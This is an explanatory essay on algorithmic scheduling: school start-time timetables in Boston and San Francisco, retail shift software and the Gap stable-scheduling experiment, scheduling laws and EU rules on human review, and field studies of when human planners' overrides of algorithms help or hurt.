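Many observers blame the plan's failure on the consultation. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, say that the plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded from the process, a view held by one of the plan's designers. The district had reached about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach. But Goodman points out that the consultation did not effectively describe how children's schedules would change, and that families could not try the model themselves. She also wants such systems to let people ask for an explanation or contest a result.

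Joichi Ito, an MIT professor whom she quotes, thinks most people would have judged the new schedule better overall if they had understood its purpose. He is less sure that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. Even a good explanation would not change the start time for a family that has to be at school by 7:15. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," Bertsimas said when the team was a finalist for a 2019 operations research award, according to K-12 Dive.

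In their own account, the district and the MIT team attribute the opposition to the size of the change. This fits the timing, since families had apparently accepted the goals and protested only when they saw the times. They also had only about nine months to rearrange jobs and childcare. Goodman suggests the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, but adds that this would have made the timetable less fair. A plan that changes little will preserve most of any unfairness in the present arrangement.

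According to Bertsimas and colleagues, Boston's school start times were unfair. The city adopted a three-slot timetable in 1990 and promised to rotate schools through the slots every five years, but never did. By 2017, economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. The high school evidence is fairly clear, since early starts harm teenagers' sleep, but the elementary school evidence is harder to interpret because the district regarded very late days as bad for young children.

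The district also compared racial groups. Under the old timetable, a start between 8:00 and 9:00 was the most common only among white students, 39 per cent of whom had one. Under the plan, about 54 per cent of students in every major group would have had one. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Disadvantaged families had also been less likely to answer the district's survey. On this view, a well-connected minority defended its advantages while the families who stood to gain were absent from the meeting.

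But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it hard to adjust. Even if good start times are shared equally, the burden may not be, because a parent with fixed shifts may lose more from a change than a parent who can work from home. The district lacked the facts to settle this. Bertsimas and colleagues say too few people answered the survey at some schools to show whether families on different incomes wanted different times for their younger children.

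These explanations can all be partly right. The plan would have been less disruptive if it had given more weight to stability, and better consultation might have revealed that people wanted this. Political influence may have determined whose objections counted. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) calls the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict" and suggests that the algorithm worsened it by making the choices so stark. The old timetable involved the same trade-offs, but it had been in place for decades and few parents saw it as a choice.

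### Thousands of options in a spreadsheet

In 2019 California passed a law requiring middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. San Francisco had until autumn 2022 to comply. In December 2020, when the district was teaching online because of the pandemic, its chief of operations contacted Delarue. Before the pandemic, the district's schools had used as many as 18 different start times.

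Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) write in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that they wanted San Francisco officials to explore the possibilities themselves, whereas in Boston the researchers had run the model and the district had chosen among the results.

For this they needed speed, so they used a much simpler estimate of transport costs. It was less accurate, but good enough to rule out timetables that would ruin the bus budget. Producing a new timetable then took tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. Bertsimas and colleagues had already said in their Boston work that the cost estimate did not need to be perfect, because enrolment changes from year to year.

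The researchers generated a few thousand good timetables and made them searchable through a Google spreadsheet. Officials could tick boxes to switch constraints on and off and see the best timetables that remained. For example, an official could require two schools to finish at the same time and see the trade-offs without asking a researcher.

A dozen constraints can eliminate nearly every option on a list of a few thousand. Suppose there are 4,000 options, and each constraint rules out half of those that are left. About four remain after ten constraints, and perhaps only one after twelve. An empty list would not prove that the request was impossible, because three possible times for each of 133 schools give about 10⁶³ timetables, and nearly all of them were never on the list. The researchers would have to solve the problem again with the new constraints, which the faster method made practical.

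By April 2021 the district had chosen a timetable in which each of its 133 schools would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. An outside modeller could easily miss this requirement, but it matters to the people who run the schools. The district saves nearly $5.5 million a year on transport.

### Two teams that wait for each other

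Delarue and colleagues also model mathematically why such projects get stuck. In their model, policymakers understand the goals and constraints but can't solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know enough about the goals. Lian calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma in an earlier summary of the work. Each team depends on the other's progress, so each spends time waiting. The main conclusion is that reducing this dependence matters more than making either team more productive.

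An example with invented numbers, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose officials need two days to study a draft timetable, the researchers need two days to turn their comments into a new draft, and the work takes ten rounds.

| Arrangement | Days for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| The teams take turns | 40 |
| The researchers work twice as fast | 30 |
| The officials work twice as fast | 30 |
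| The officials produce new drafts themselves with a tool | 20 |

The researchers could match the tool by speed alone only if they answered instantly. The tool also frees them to improve the cost estimate while the officials explore. But if the tool takes more than ten days to build, doubling the researchers' speed would be better for a project of ten rounds, and the tool would be the better choice only for a longer project.

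Delarue and colleagues conclude that improving interactive tools is more worthwhile than speeding up algorithms. However, their own interactive tool depended on a fast algorithm. Computing 3,000 timetables on one computer would take about two months at 30 minutes each, but 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Their advice makes most sense once a solver is fast enough for people to use in a meeting, because further speed would then save very little time.

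The model also assumes that both teams work towards a shared goal. Researchers and school officials may roughly share one, but Boston's families did not, because some could gain only if others lost.

### What San Francisco's families thought

In 2022 the district surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff, and Delarue and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that the approach worked. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) describes those surveyed as elementary school families and staff and reports that a majority approved of the changes.

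*Surprise?* (2023), a student poster by Shrey Patel at Georgia Tech, gives more detail, based on 6,304 responses, mostly from parents. The larger figure may count the people the district asked rather than those who answered. The average rating was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), slightly above neutral. Correcting for differences in response rates between groups changed the average by no more than 0.04.

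Satisfaction depended heavily on whether parents got the time they wanted.

| Start time the parents received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these three groups cover everyone who answered, an overall average of 3.26 means that between 39 and 63 per cent of parents got their first choice. Among racial groups, the averages were highest for Pacific Islander families (3.68) and Asian families (3.41), and lowest for African American families (2.98) and American Indian or Alaskan Native families (2.90).

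The figures suggest that the process did little to make people accept a start time they disliked. Parents who got their third choice were about as unhappy as one would expect under any procedure. San Francisco's timetable probably survived for other reasons. For example, enough families may have got a time they liked, or the unhappy ones may have had little chance of reversing it.

### Is it a fair comparison?

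The result may not show that Boston had a better algorithm and San Francisco a better process, because the two cities differed in other ways that could explain it.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Public schools | 125 | 133 |
| Outside pressure to change | No legal deadline | State law, with a deadline of autumn 2022 |
| Before the change | Most start times dated from 1990 | Lessons were online |
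| Notice given to families | About nine months | About four months |
| Role of officials | Chose among scenarios that researchers produced | Explored options themselves |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in December 2017 | In use from August 2021 |

Opponents in Boston could keep the old timetable by stopping the new one, so delay was a good strategy. In San Francisco the old timetable broke the law, so delay was a poor strategy and anyone who disliked the plan had to argue for a different one.

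The school closures also made the change easier. Boston's plan would have upset arrangements that families were using every day, but many San Francisco families had already lost theirs and would have had to make new ones when classrooms reopened, whatever time school started. Delarue calls this "an opportunity to start with a clean slate".

Short notice alone can't explain why Boston's plan failed, because San Francisco's families had less than half as much notice. Short notice probably matters more, though, when families have a routine to lose.

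The San Francisco project is weaker evidence on whether letting the public use the model would have helped. Drossman and colleagues include parents among the stakeholders who used the city's interactive tools, but UVA Darden describes the spreadsheet as a tool for policymakers. If officials were the main users, the project tested whether they can find a workable compromise faster, and Goodman's proposal to let families try out the model remains largely untested.

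The designers had also learned from Boston, so some of San Francisco's success may be due to their experience rather than to the tool. Other California districts had to meet the same deadline during the same pandemic, many of them presumably without such a tool. Comparing San Francisco's timetables, costs and protests with theirs would test the tool much better than comparing San Francisco with Boston.

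## Work schedules and the employees who live by them

Boston's parents filled a committee meeting with protest signs, and the district withdrew its timetable within weeks. Shop staff seldom have that much influence over their hours. A retailer's head office buys the scheduling software and sets each store's labour budget, a store manager runs the software, and the sales assistants work the shifts. The software accounts for the assistants' need for a night's sleep or a regular day for childcare only if someone else includes it in the formulation.

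### From a sales forecast to a shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert et al., 2018) describes how retailers usually build a schedule. To plan week 20, the finance department starts with the store's sales or customer traffic in week 20 of the previous year, and a program adjusts that figure for business trends and the weather. The company then converts expected sales into hours of labour. The software gives those hours to full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers according to when they have said they can work.

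The last step is an optimisation problem. Workday's *Concept* (2024), a guide for administrators of one such product, describes an engine that designs the shifts and assigns them to workers at the same time. Qualifications, shift lengths and minimum rest between shifts are hard constraints. Labour cost, coverage of demand, consistency from week to week and workers' preferences are soft constraints, each with a weight from 0 to 100. The engine also has a built-in order of importance, in which labour cost comes sixth of nine and workers' preferred days and times come last. So the software can represent much of what staff care about, but the employer can set the weight of any preference to zero.

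A solver that mainly minimises labour cost can easily produce awkward hours. Suppose a café needs two people from 8:00 to 10:00 and again from 14:00 to 16:00, but only one in between. Two employees are free that day, each paid 15 dollars an hour. If both work straight through, the café pays for 16 hours, or 240 dollars. The solver can save 60 dollars by sending one of them away, unpaid, from 10:00 to 14:00. This arrangement, called a split shift, takes up eight hours of that person's day for four hours' pay.

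Short notice saves money too, because forecasts tend to improve as the day approaches. The extreme case is the on-call shift, in which employees must be ready to work but may have their hours cancelled (Fortune, 2015). If the café has an even chance of needing a third person for four hours, a firm shift costs 60 dollars and an on-call shift costs 30 dollars on average, though the employee has to keep the time free in both cases.

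A solver can assign someone a closing shift followed by an opening one, known in the trade as a "clopening", even when this saves nothing. The wage bill may be the same whoever opens the café, so without a rest rule the solver may pick the person who locked up at 23:00. The ward's solver could return three nights in a row for the same reason. If only two employees hold keys and one earns less, minimising cost favours giving the lower-paid one both shifts.

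### Starbucks in 2014

On 13 August 2014 the New York Times published Jodi Kantor's account of Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old Starbucks barista and single mother who was trying to arrange childcare, classes and transport around hours that varied wildly. According to Fast Casual (2014), a restaurant trade site, Kantor traced much of the chaos to the company's scheduling software and to pressure on managers to keep staffing costs low. Hill (2014), in *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*, mentions late-night shifts followed by a 4 a.m. start.

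Starbucks responded the next day. It promised to update the software to make hours more consistent, to post schedules a week ahead, and to let staff with commutes of more than an hour move to a nearer café, HuffPost reported. It would also discourage managers from scheduling a closing shift and an opening shift back to back. The changes applied to 130,000 workers.

But managers told to avoid such shifts still had to keep labour costs down. Some workers doubted that every manager would comply, and some feared losing shifts if they complained, according to Chain Store Age's *Starbucks' scheduling changes unlikely to ease worker burdens*. A year later the Center for Popular Democracy (2015) reported that employees across the country had seen little change. The group campaigns for better schedules, so its account isn't neutral.

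The clothing chain Gap went further in 2015, when it abolished on-call shifts. It made the ban a hard constraint in its scheduling system, so managers could not enter an on-call shift, and Williams and colleagues found that the practice stopped at once. Gap also told managers to publish schedules two weeks ahead, but the system did not enforce this, so managers could put it off in a busy week. Publishing early took longer to become routine, and three of the 28 stores they studied, all with chronic turnover of managers, hardly complied.

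### Sleep, income and children

Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett interviewed working parents who struggled to match childcare to changing hours and could not count on a steady income. Large surveys at the time did not measure these problems well, so the two researchers founded The Shift Project, which now has the largest American dataset on hourly service workers' schedules and well-being.

*Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, a 2019 brief from The Shift Project, reports that half of the 27,792 service workers surveyed had at least moderate psychological distress. The Shift Project also reports that stable, predictable hours were more strongly related to the workers' well-being than hourly pay was.

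In *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020) used answers from more than 16,000 workers in 2018 and 2019. Most kinds of schedule instability were more strongly associated with poor sleep than were two of its well-known causes, having a pre-school child and working regular night shifts.

Unstable hours also make pay unstable. In a representative American survey from 2016, which Williams and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of hourly workers said that their weekly hours fluctuated, by an average of 38 per cent of their usual hours. For somebody who normally works 20 hours a week at 15 dollars an hour, weekly pay of 300 dollars would vary by about 114 dollars. Only 17 per cent decided how many hours they worked.

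When schedules change at the last minute, workers are more likely to leave a child alone or with a young sibling, according to the UCSF School of Nursing, where Harknett works. Safety+Health's *Unpredictable schedules adversely affect worker well-being* reports on a later survey of nearly 5,400 service workers in Michigan, in which 71 per cent said unpredictable schedules caused them difficulties with family or personal matters and 67 per cent said they caused difficulties with paying bills.

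These surveys compare different people, so they can't prove that the schedules caused the problems. People in poor health or with few other options may be more likely to end up in jobs with erratic hours. Each worker also reports both their schedule and their sleep, and a tired, unhappy worker may remember the schedule as worse than it was. Large samples don't remove these biases. An experiment could remove them by randomly choosing which stores offer steadier hours.

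### The experiment at Gap

Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan persuaded Gap to run a scheduling experiment in 28 stores, 15 around San Francisco and 13 around Chicago, from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores made the scheduling changes and nine served as controls. Three of the 19 had already taken part in a pilot and continued with the changes, so only 25 stores were assigned at random. Managers agreed to take part before they knew which group their stores would be in.

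Gap had just introduced two weeks' notice and abolished on-call shifts in all its American stores, so those rules applied to both groups. Williams and colleagues tested five further changes:

- Shifts start and end at standard times.
- Each employee works similar days and times from week to week.
- A core team of part-timers can expect at least 20 hours a week, though without a firm guarantee.
- Employees can swap shifts through an app without asking a manager.
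- Stores that seem understaffed at certain times get extra hours, outside their normal budget.

For the experiment, Gap did not change how its software generated schedules. Managers in the treatment stores overrode part or all of the software's schedules more than half the time.

The changes made hours only modestly steadier, reducing week-to-week variation relative to the average by 4 per cent for an employee with average length of service. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the peer-reviewed paper on the experiment, reports that sales rose by 3.3 per cent and labour fell by 1.8 per cent, which together raised productivity by 5.1 per cent. The first report, four years earlier, had put the rise in median sales at 7 per cent.

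The later figures compare all the treatment stores with all the control stores, whether or not managers made the changes. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports a productivity gain of 16.4 per cent when the estimate accounts for how fully managers made them. That estimate requires stronger assumptions, so 5.1 per cent is the safer figure.

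People with regular shifts could plan their buses and childcare, so fewer of them arrived late. The stores saved on labour by paying for less extra time to cover the gaps, not by cutting scheduled hours. Sales rose because staff turned more visitors into buyers and sold them more expensive goods. Managers said that people who worked the same shift every week learned its tasks, such as which signs to put up for the Tuesday promotion.

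Another explanation is that the managers gave the steadier schedules to their best people. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reports that Kesavan said they seemed to have picked more experienced staff. In that case, some of the extra sales came from experience, and a store that gave everyone steady hours might gain less. The two explanations overlap, though, since better hours may be why fewer of the experienced employees left the treatment stores.

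Employees in the experiment also slept better, according to *Study finds small scheduling improvements boost health and well-being* (2019). Only about half of the staff answered the surveys, so this result is less reliable than the sales figures, which came from company records. But the finding agrees with the Shift Project's much larger surveys, and differences in who takes which job can't easily explain it.

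### What the cost model left out

It may seem odd that a schedule designed to help staff could also earn more than one designed to save money. If Gap's software had already found the most profitable schedule, any change should have reduced profit. But the software treated sales as a forecast that the schedule could not affect:

```
what the software counts    wages(schedule)
what the company earns      margin × sales(schedule) − wages(schedule)
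```

The extra sales from steadier schedules can be worth much more than the wage savings that the software counts. The stores in the experiment sold about 125 dollars' worth of goods per hour of labour, so a store with weekly sales of 100,000 dollars uses about 800 hours. If staff earn 12 dollars an hour and the store keeps 35 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, a 3.3 per cent rise in sales adds 1,155 dollars a week, while a 1.8 per cent cut in labour saves 173 dollars. A solver that counts only wages misses nearly seven-eighths of the benefit. It would reject a steadier schedule that cost an extra 500 dollars in wages, even if the added sales brought in 1,155 dollars.

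Williams and colleagues list other costs that the software left out, including hiring and training replacements, misplaced stock, theft and the managers' own time. One manager used to spend three to four hours writing a schedule, but needed only an hour and a half once the shifts became regular. Forecasts based on last year's sales can also hide the damage from poor staffing. If a store loses sales this year because it is poorly staffed, next year's forecast will be lower and the store will get fewer staff hours.

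Gap's managers could see many of these costs, but head office discouraged them from changing the software's schedules. Some people there attributed the managers' complaints to "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors promoted. Head office receives payroll figures every week, but nobody records when a customer leaves because she can't find her size.

Correcting the cost model would help Gap, but it would not give employees everything they wanted. About half of the part-timers wanted more hours, and the average employee got none. If steadier hours helped stockroom staff sleep without raising sales, nothing in a perfect profit model would lead a solver to provide them. Somebody would have to decide how much money the company should give up for its employees' sleep, much as the ward manager had to decide about Ana's. Gap shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days when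 the study ended, and told the New York Times that it had not committed to changes like those in the experiment.

### What employers say

At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours, although most retailers assume they need flexible staff because customer demand varies. Store managers blamed much of the remaining variation on head office, which changed deliveries, promotions and executives' visits at short notice. One manager had four days' warning of a visit and added 100 to 150 hours of work.

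A company-wide model could treat the date of a promotion as a decision variable and the disruption to staff as a cost. Employers could fairly reply that a late promotion sometimes earns more than the disruption costs, and the experiment did not test this.

Changing every store would also cost more than the trial. Williams and colleagues counted only one direct expense, about $31,200 for extra staffing. They had no good estimate of the managers' time, and they say a company-wide change might require new software.

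Some employees, particularly students, like short or irregular hours, and several managers could not find enough people who wanted 20 hours a week. This is a good reason not to impose one pattern on everyone. But the company partly caused the shortage itself. Of its part-timers, 49 per cent had a second job, and people who can't rely on one employer for enough hours have to be less available to it.

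The hardest objection to answer is that if steadier schedules pay, competition should already have driven retailers to adopt them. Hidden costs and short-term targets at head office explain why it might not have. The experiment covered one clothing chain for nine months, in stores whose managers had agreed to take part. It refutes the claim that steadier hours must cost money, but is much weaker evidence that they would pay in a restaurant or a warehouse.

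### American scheduling laws

A law can protect staff even when their comfort is not profitable. By early 2018, San Francisco, Seattle, New York City, Emeryville in California, and the states of Oregon and New York had passed scheduling laws, and at least 13 more local proposals were pending. According to Equitable Growth, more places were debating or introducing such rules in 2022. These laws apply to the schedule itself, whether a solver or a person drew it up.

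San Francisco's rules for chain stores show how legal duties can enter a formulation in different ways.

| Duty | What it means for the solver |
|---|---|
| Give two weeks' notice | A deadline, so the solver has to use an older forecast |
| Pay staff extra for later changes | A penalty in the objective |
| Offer extra hours to current part-timers before hiring | A strict order of priorities |
| Give a good-faith estimate of the work schedule | A target, if the modeller adds a penalty for missing it |

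The second duty, often called predictability pay, is a soft constraint whose penalty is paid to the inconvenienced employee. Suppose a four-hour shift at 15 dollars an hour earns the café 40 dollars more than it costs in wages if enough customers come. If the café can cancel the shift for free, it gains by putting somebody on call, however small the chance of needing them. If it has to pay 30 dollars for a cancellation, its expected gain is 40p − 30(1 − p), where p is the chance of needing the shift. This is positive only when p is above about 43 per cent. The penalty therefore removes only the on-call shifts least likely to be needed, so a legislature that wants to end the practice needs a ban.

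Employers sometimes say that scheduling rules are too complicated to follow. Gleason, an advocate for scheduling reform, told Oregon's legislators that employers can program staffing rules into their systems, which can also record how much notice each employee received. Inspectors could then use those records as evidence.

Schneider and Harknett used their survey data to simulate the effects of scheduling laws and minimum wage laws. The Russell Sage Foundation reports that higher wages and more stable schedules were both associated with less distress, better sleep and greater happiness. But such a simulation assumes that employers obey the law and that the associations in the data are causal. A direct evaluation would follow workers before and after a law took effect and compare them with similar workers elsewhere. The Shift Project's repeated surveys make such comparisons possible. The Gap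 experiment provides little evidence about the laws' effects, since San Francisco's ordinances covered only five of the stores in the experiment.

### Human review under European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, relies more on disclosure and human review. It covers companies, such as food delivery services, that use websites or apps to organise work that customers request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. These decisions include those about working time and work assignments. Most of the rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

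An ordinary shop that schedules its own staff will usually fall outside this definition, even if it uses the same solver as a delivery company. But firms that don't think of themselves as gig platforms may qualify if they sell services online and manage the work by algorithm, as Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) points out. Member states may go further than the directive requires, but Germany said in May 2026 that it did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

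Platforms must tell workers the main parameters of an automated decision system and their relative importance, which for a solver would include something close to the weights in its objective. They must give workers' representatives this information before introducing the system or changing it in ways that affect working conditions. Workers can also ask for an explanation of any automated decision, and only a human may close a worker's account. As with any published formula, the representatives still have to check for missing factors, such as rest.

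Member states had to turn these rules into national law by 2 December 2026, and most missed the deadline. Two days before it, Human Rights Watch reported in *EU* (2026) that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had complied. Eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The European Commission can take the late countries to court, but until they pass their laws, most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers will go without the new protections.

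The EU's AI Act is more likely to apply to a shop's scheduling software. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some used to manage workers. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists task allocation based on people's behaviour, traits or characteristics as one such use. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category, which the law firm Faegre Drinker interprets to mean that shift-scheduling algorithms are presumed to be high-risk.

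Some schedulers may still fall outside the Act, which applies only to AI systems. A conventional solver that learns nothing from data may not be one, although Workday describes its own engine as using artificial intelligence. A program that considers only availability and qualifications is also less clearly covered than one that gives the best hours to whoever sold the most last month. Providers can claim exemptions, including one for narrow procedural tasks. But a tool that materially influences the decision can be high-risk even if a store manager makes the final decision, as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

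The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027. One of them, in *Article 14*, is to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

### What a reviewer needs

Gap's store managers could already change any schedule before they published it, but they had good reasons not to. If a store exceeded its hours, head office sent the whole district an email with that store marked in red. The software also made it hard to copy a good schedule from one week to the next, so managers had to make the same corrections again.

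A reviewer therefore needs protection as well as authority. The Platform Work Directive requires that the people who oversee a platform's decisions have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it forbids the company to dismiss or discipline them for doing so. An employer could undermine these safeguards without disciplining anybody, for example by setting a labour budget too small for any humane schedule. A reviewer of shop schedules would also need some labour hours held in reserve for corrections.

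The manager who approves a schedule also needs time to review it. If a store has 200 shifts a week and she has ten minutes to approve them, she can spend three seconds on each. Software can help by picking out the shifts that need attention, such as an opening shift soon after a closing one or a week in which someone's hours fall by half. Workday's engine scores each schedule on consistency, coverage, labour cost, and workers' preferred hours and types of work. It has no separate score for whether people got the days and times they asked for, so a manager who reads only the scores could miss it when they didn't.

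Some of what she needs to know isn't in the software. An employee may have a second job or a child who has just changed nurseries, and will mention it only if complaining is safe. The Starbucks workers who feared losing shifts had a reason to keep quiet. Staff may speak more freely to an elected representative than to the manager who assigns their hours.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that European law still pays too little attention to the quality of oversight. One useful test of that quality is whether a reviewer's objection can change the formulation. If a platform's review finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the EU Platform Work Directive requires the platform to prevent further such decisions, if necessary by modifying the system or ceasing to use it. A store manager, by contrast, can only override her own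 store's schedules, so at a chain like Gap a new rest rule would have to come from head office.

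## When planners should overrule the solver

Managers in Gap's treatment stores changed part or all of the software's schedules more than half the time, and sales in those stores rose. Some of the changes may still have been mistakes. A planner who is allowed to override a solver has to decide when to do so, and her employer has to decide how much weight her changes deserve.

An override can't improve an optimal solution as the solver measures it. The changed solution scores the same, scores worse or breaks a hard constraint. If the solver stopped early, a person may find something slightly better, but a longer run would find it too. An employer who judges overrides by the objective will therefore count nearly all of them as losses. To find out whether any were worth making, someone has to consider what the formulation leaves out.

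### One change, three possible reasons

Suppose the solver gives Ana Monday to Wednesday, Ben Thursday to Saturday and Cleo Sunday, for 1,520 euros. The manager moves Thursday from Ben to Cleo, and the software logs a change that costs 40 euros.

The planner may know that Ben has an evening class on Thursdays that isn't in the system. She may have the same facts as the solver but think it worth 40 euros to give Cleo a second night. Or she may have misread the calendar and believe that Thursday would be Ben's fourth night. The formulation lacks both the fact about Ben's class and the priority of giving Cleo more work. The misreading only adds cost, but the log entry is the same in all three cases.

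A planner's priorities justify overruling the solver only if she has the authority to set them. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010), a study of a supermarket chain, notes that store managers may ignore an ordering system's advice because their incentives differ from its goal of minimising cost. A manager whose boss complains about empty shelves but not about spoiled food has a reason to order too much. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selective overrides when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but that overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

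Overrides are common. Boasson (2007), in *Human Aspects of Scheduling*, cites studies in which users rejected such systems' recommendations an average of 30 to 40 per cent of the time, although an analyst at one large company put the figure at about 10 per cent. Boasson adds that nobody understands the reasons well.

### Packers who take a bigger box

In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which box to use and what order to pack the items in. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by taking a larger box. The switches slowed packing.

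Sun and colleagues distinguish "information deviations", in which the packer knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution, from "complexity deviations", in which the packer can't or won't follow the instructions exactly. A complexity deviation isn't always a misjudgement. The software may show that eight items fit into the smallest box, but packing them by hand may take several attempts, and an algorithm designed mainly to fill boxes doesn't account for that extra work.

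The researchers trained a program to predict the switches instead of forbidding them, and the new algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start for the packages most likely to be switched. They assigned orders at random to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Larger boxes may use more material, but fewer delays save more than the material costs, according to the Olin Blog, published by a business school where one of the researchers taught.

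The trial shows that a company can gain by planning for overrides. It did not compare warehouses that allow overrides with warehouses that ban them.

### Car parts that merchants refused to drop

Saravanan Kesavan, one of the researchers behind the Gap experiment, tested overrides more directly with Tarun Kushwaha at an American car parts retailer. A tool flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores, and the company's buyers, called merchants, rejected more than half of its choices. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how, for 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

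*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. But overrides raised profit by more than 23 per cent for parts that were new to the market. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline.

The researchers explain that a new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but merchants can ask their suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle replacements and buy the parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see demand before an independent retailer does. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers have these conversations all the time.

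Without the random assignment, nobody would have seen what the rejected recommendations would have earned. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, summarises a theoretical paper by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person's decisions affect which outcomes she can check, so she may never be sure whether the machine is better than she is.

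### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In a later experiment at a car parts chain, merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that this raised profit by 4.92 per cent on average, compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

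The experiments differed in the decisions being made as well as in how the merchants intervened, so they can't show how much of the difference in results came from where the merchants intervened. There is still some reason for people to change a solver's inputs and leave its outputs alone, since a merchant who has heard that a part will sell well may have no idea how many each store should hold.

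In their *Web Appendix*, Kesavan and colleagues work out when a merchant's change makes a forecast more accurate. They write ε for the algorithm's error and η for the change, so the new error is ε + η.

```
var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

the variance falls only if   cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)
or, as a correlation,        ρ < −½ (σ_η / σ_ε)
```

The changes add their own scatter, var(η), to the forecast errors. To make up for it, they must tend to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. If the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and the changes one of 4, the correlation between errors and changes must be below −0.2 for the forecast to improve. If the changes are as large as the errors, it must be below −0.5. A merchant can therefore have inside knowledge and still make the forecast worse, and needs better information to make a large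 change than a small one.

In the experiment, the variance of the changes was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181. But the fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97 per cent of the gain in profit, and the changes reduced profit on some low-margin products. By these figures, the chain would have gained slightly more if merchants had reviewed only the top 30 per cent of products by margin.

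How often people intervene is a poor guide to how much they know. The merchants often changed forecasts even where they had little to add. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82 per cent of high-margin items and 79 per cent of low-margin ones.

Forecast accuracy was also an imperfect guide to profit. The merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but there was no clear difference in how much they improved the forecasts for the two groups.

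### People and AI against the better of the two

Field experiments on overrides are rare, but there are many laboratory experiments on people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

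The combinations did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

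Whether people improve on an AI's answers can depend on their own skill, as shown in a study by Cabrera and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The AI system was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at telling when to trust themselves. In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro's team studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a planner does.

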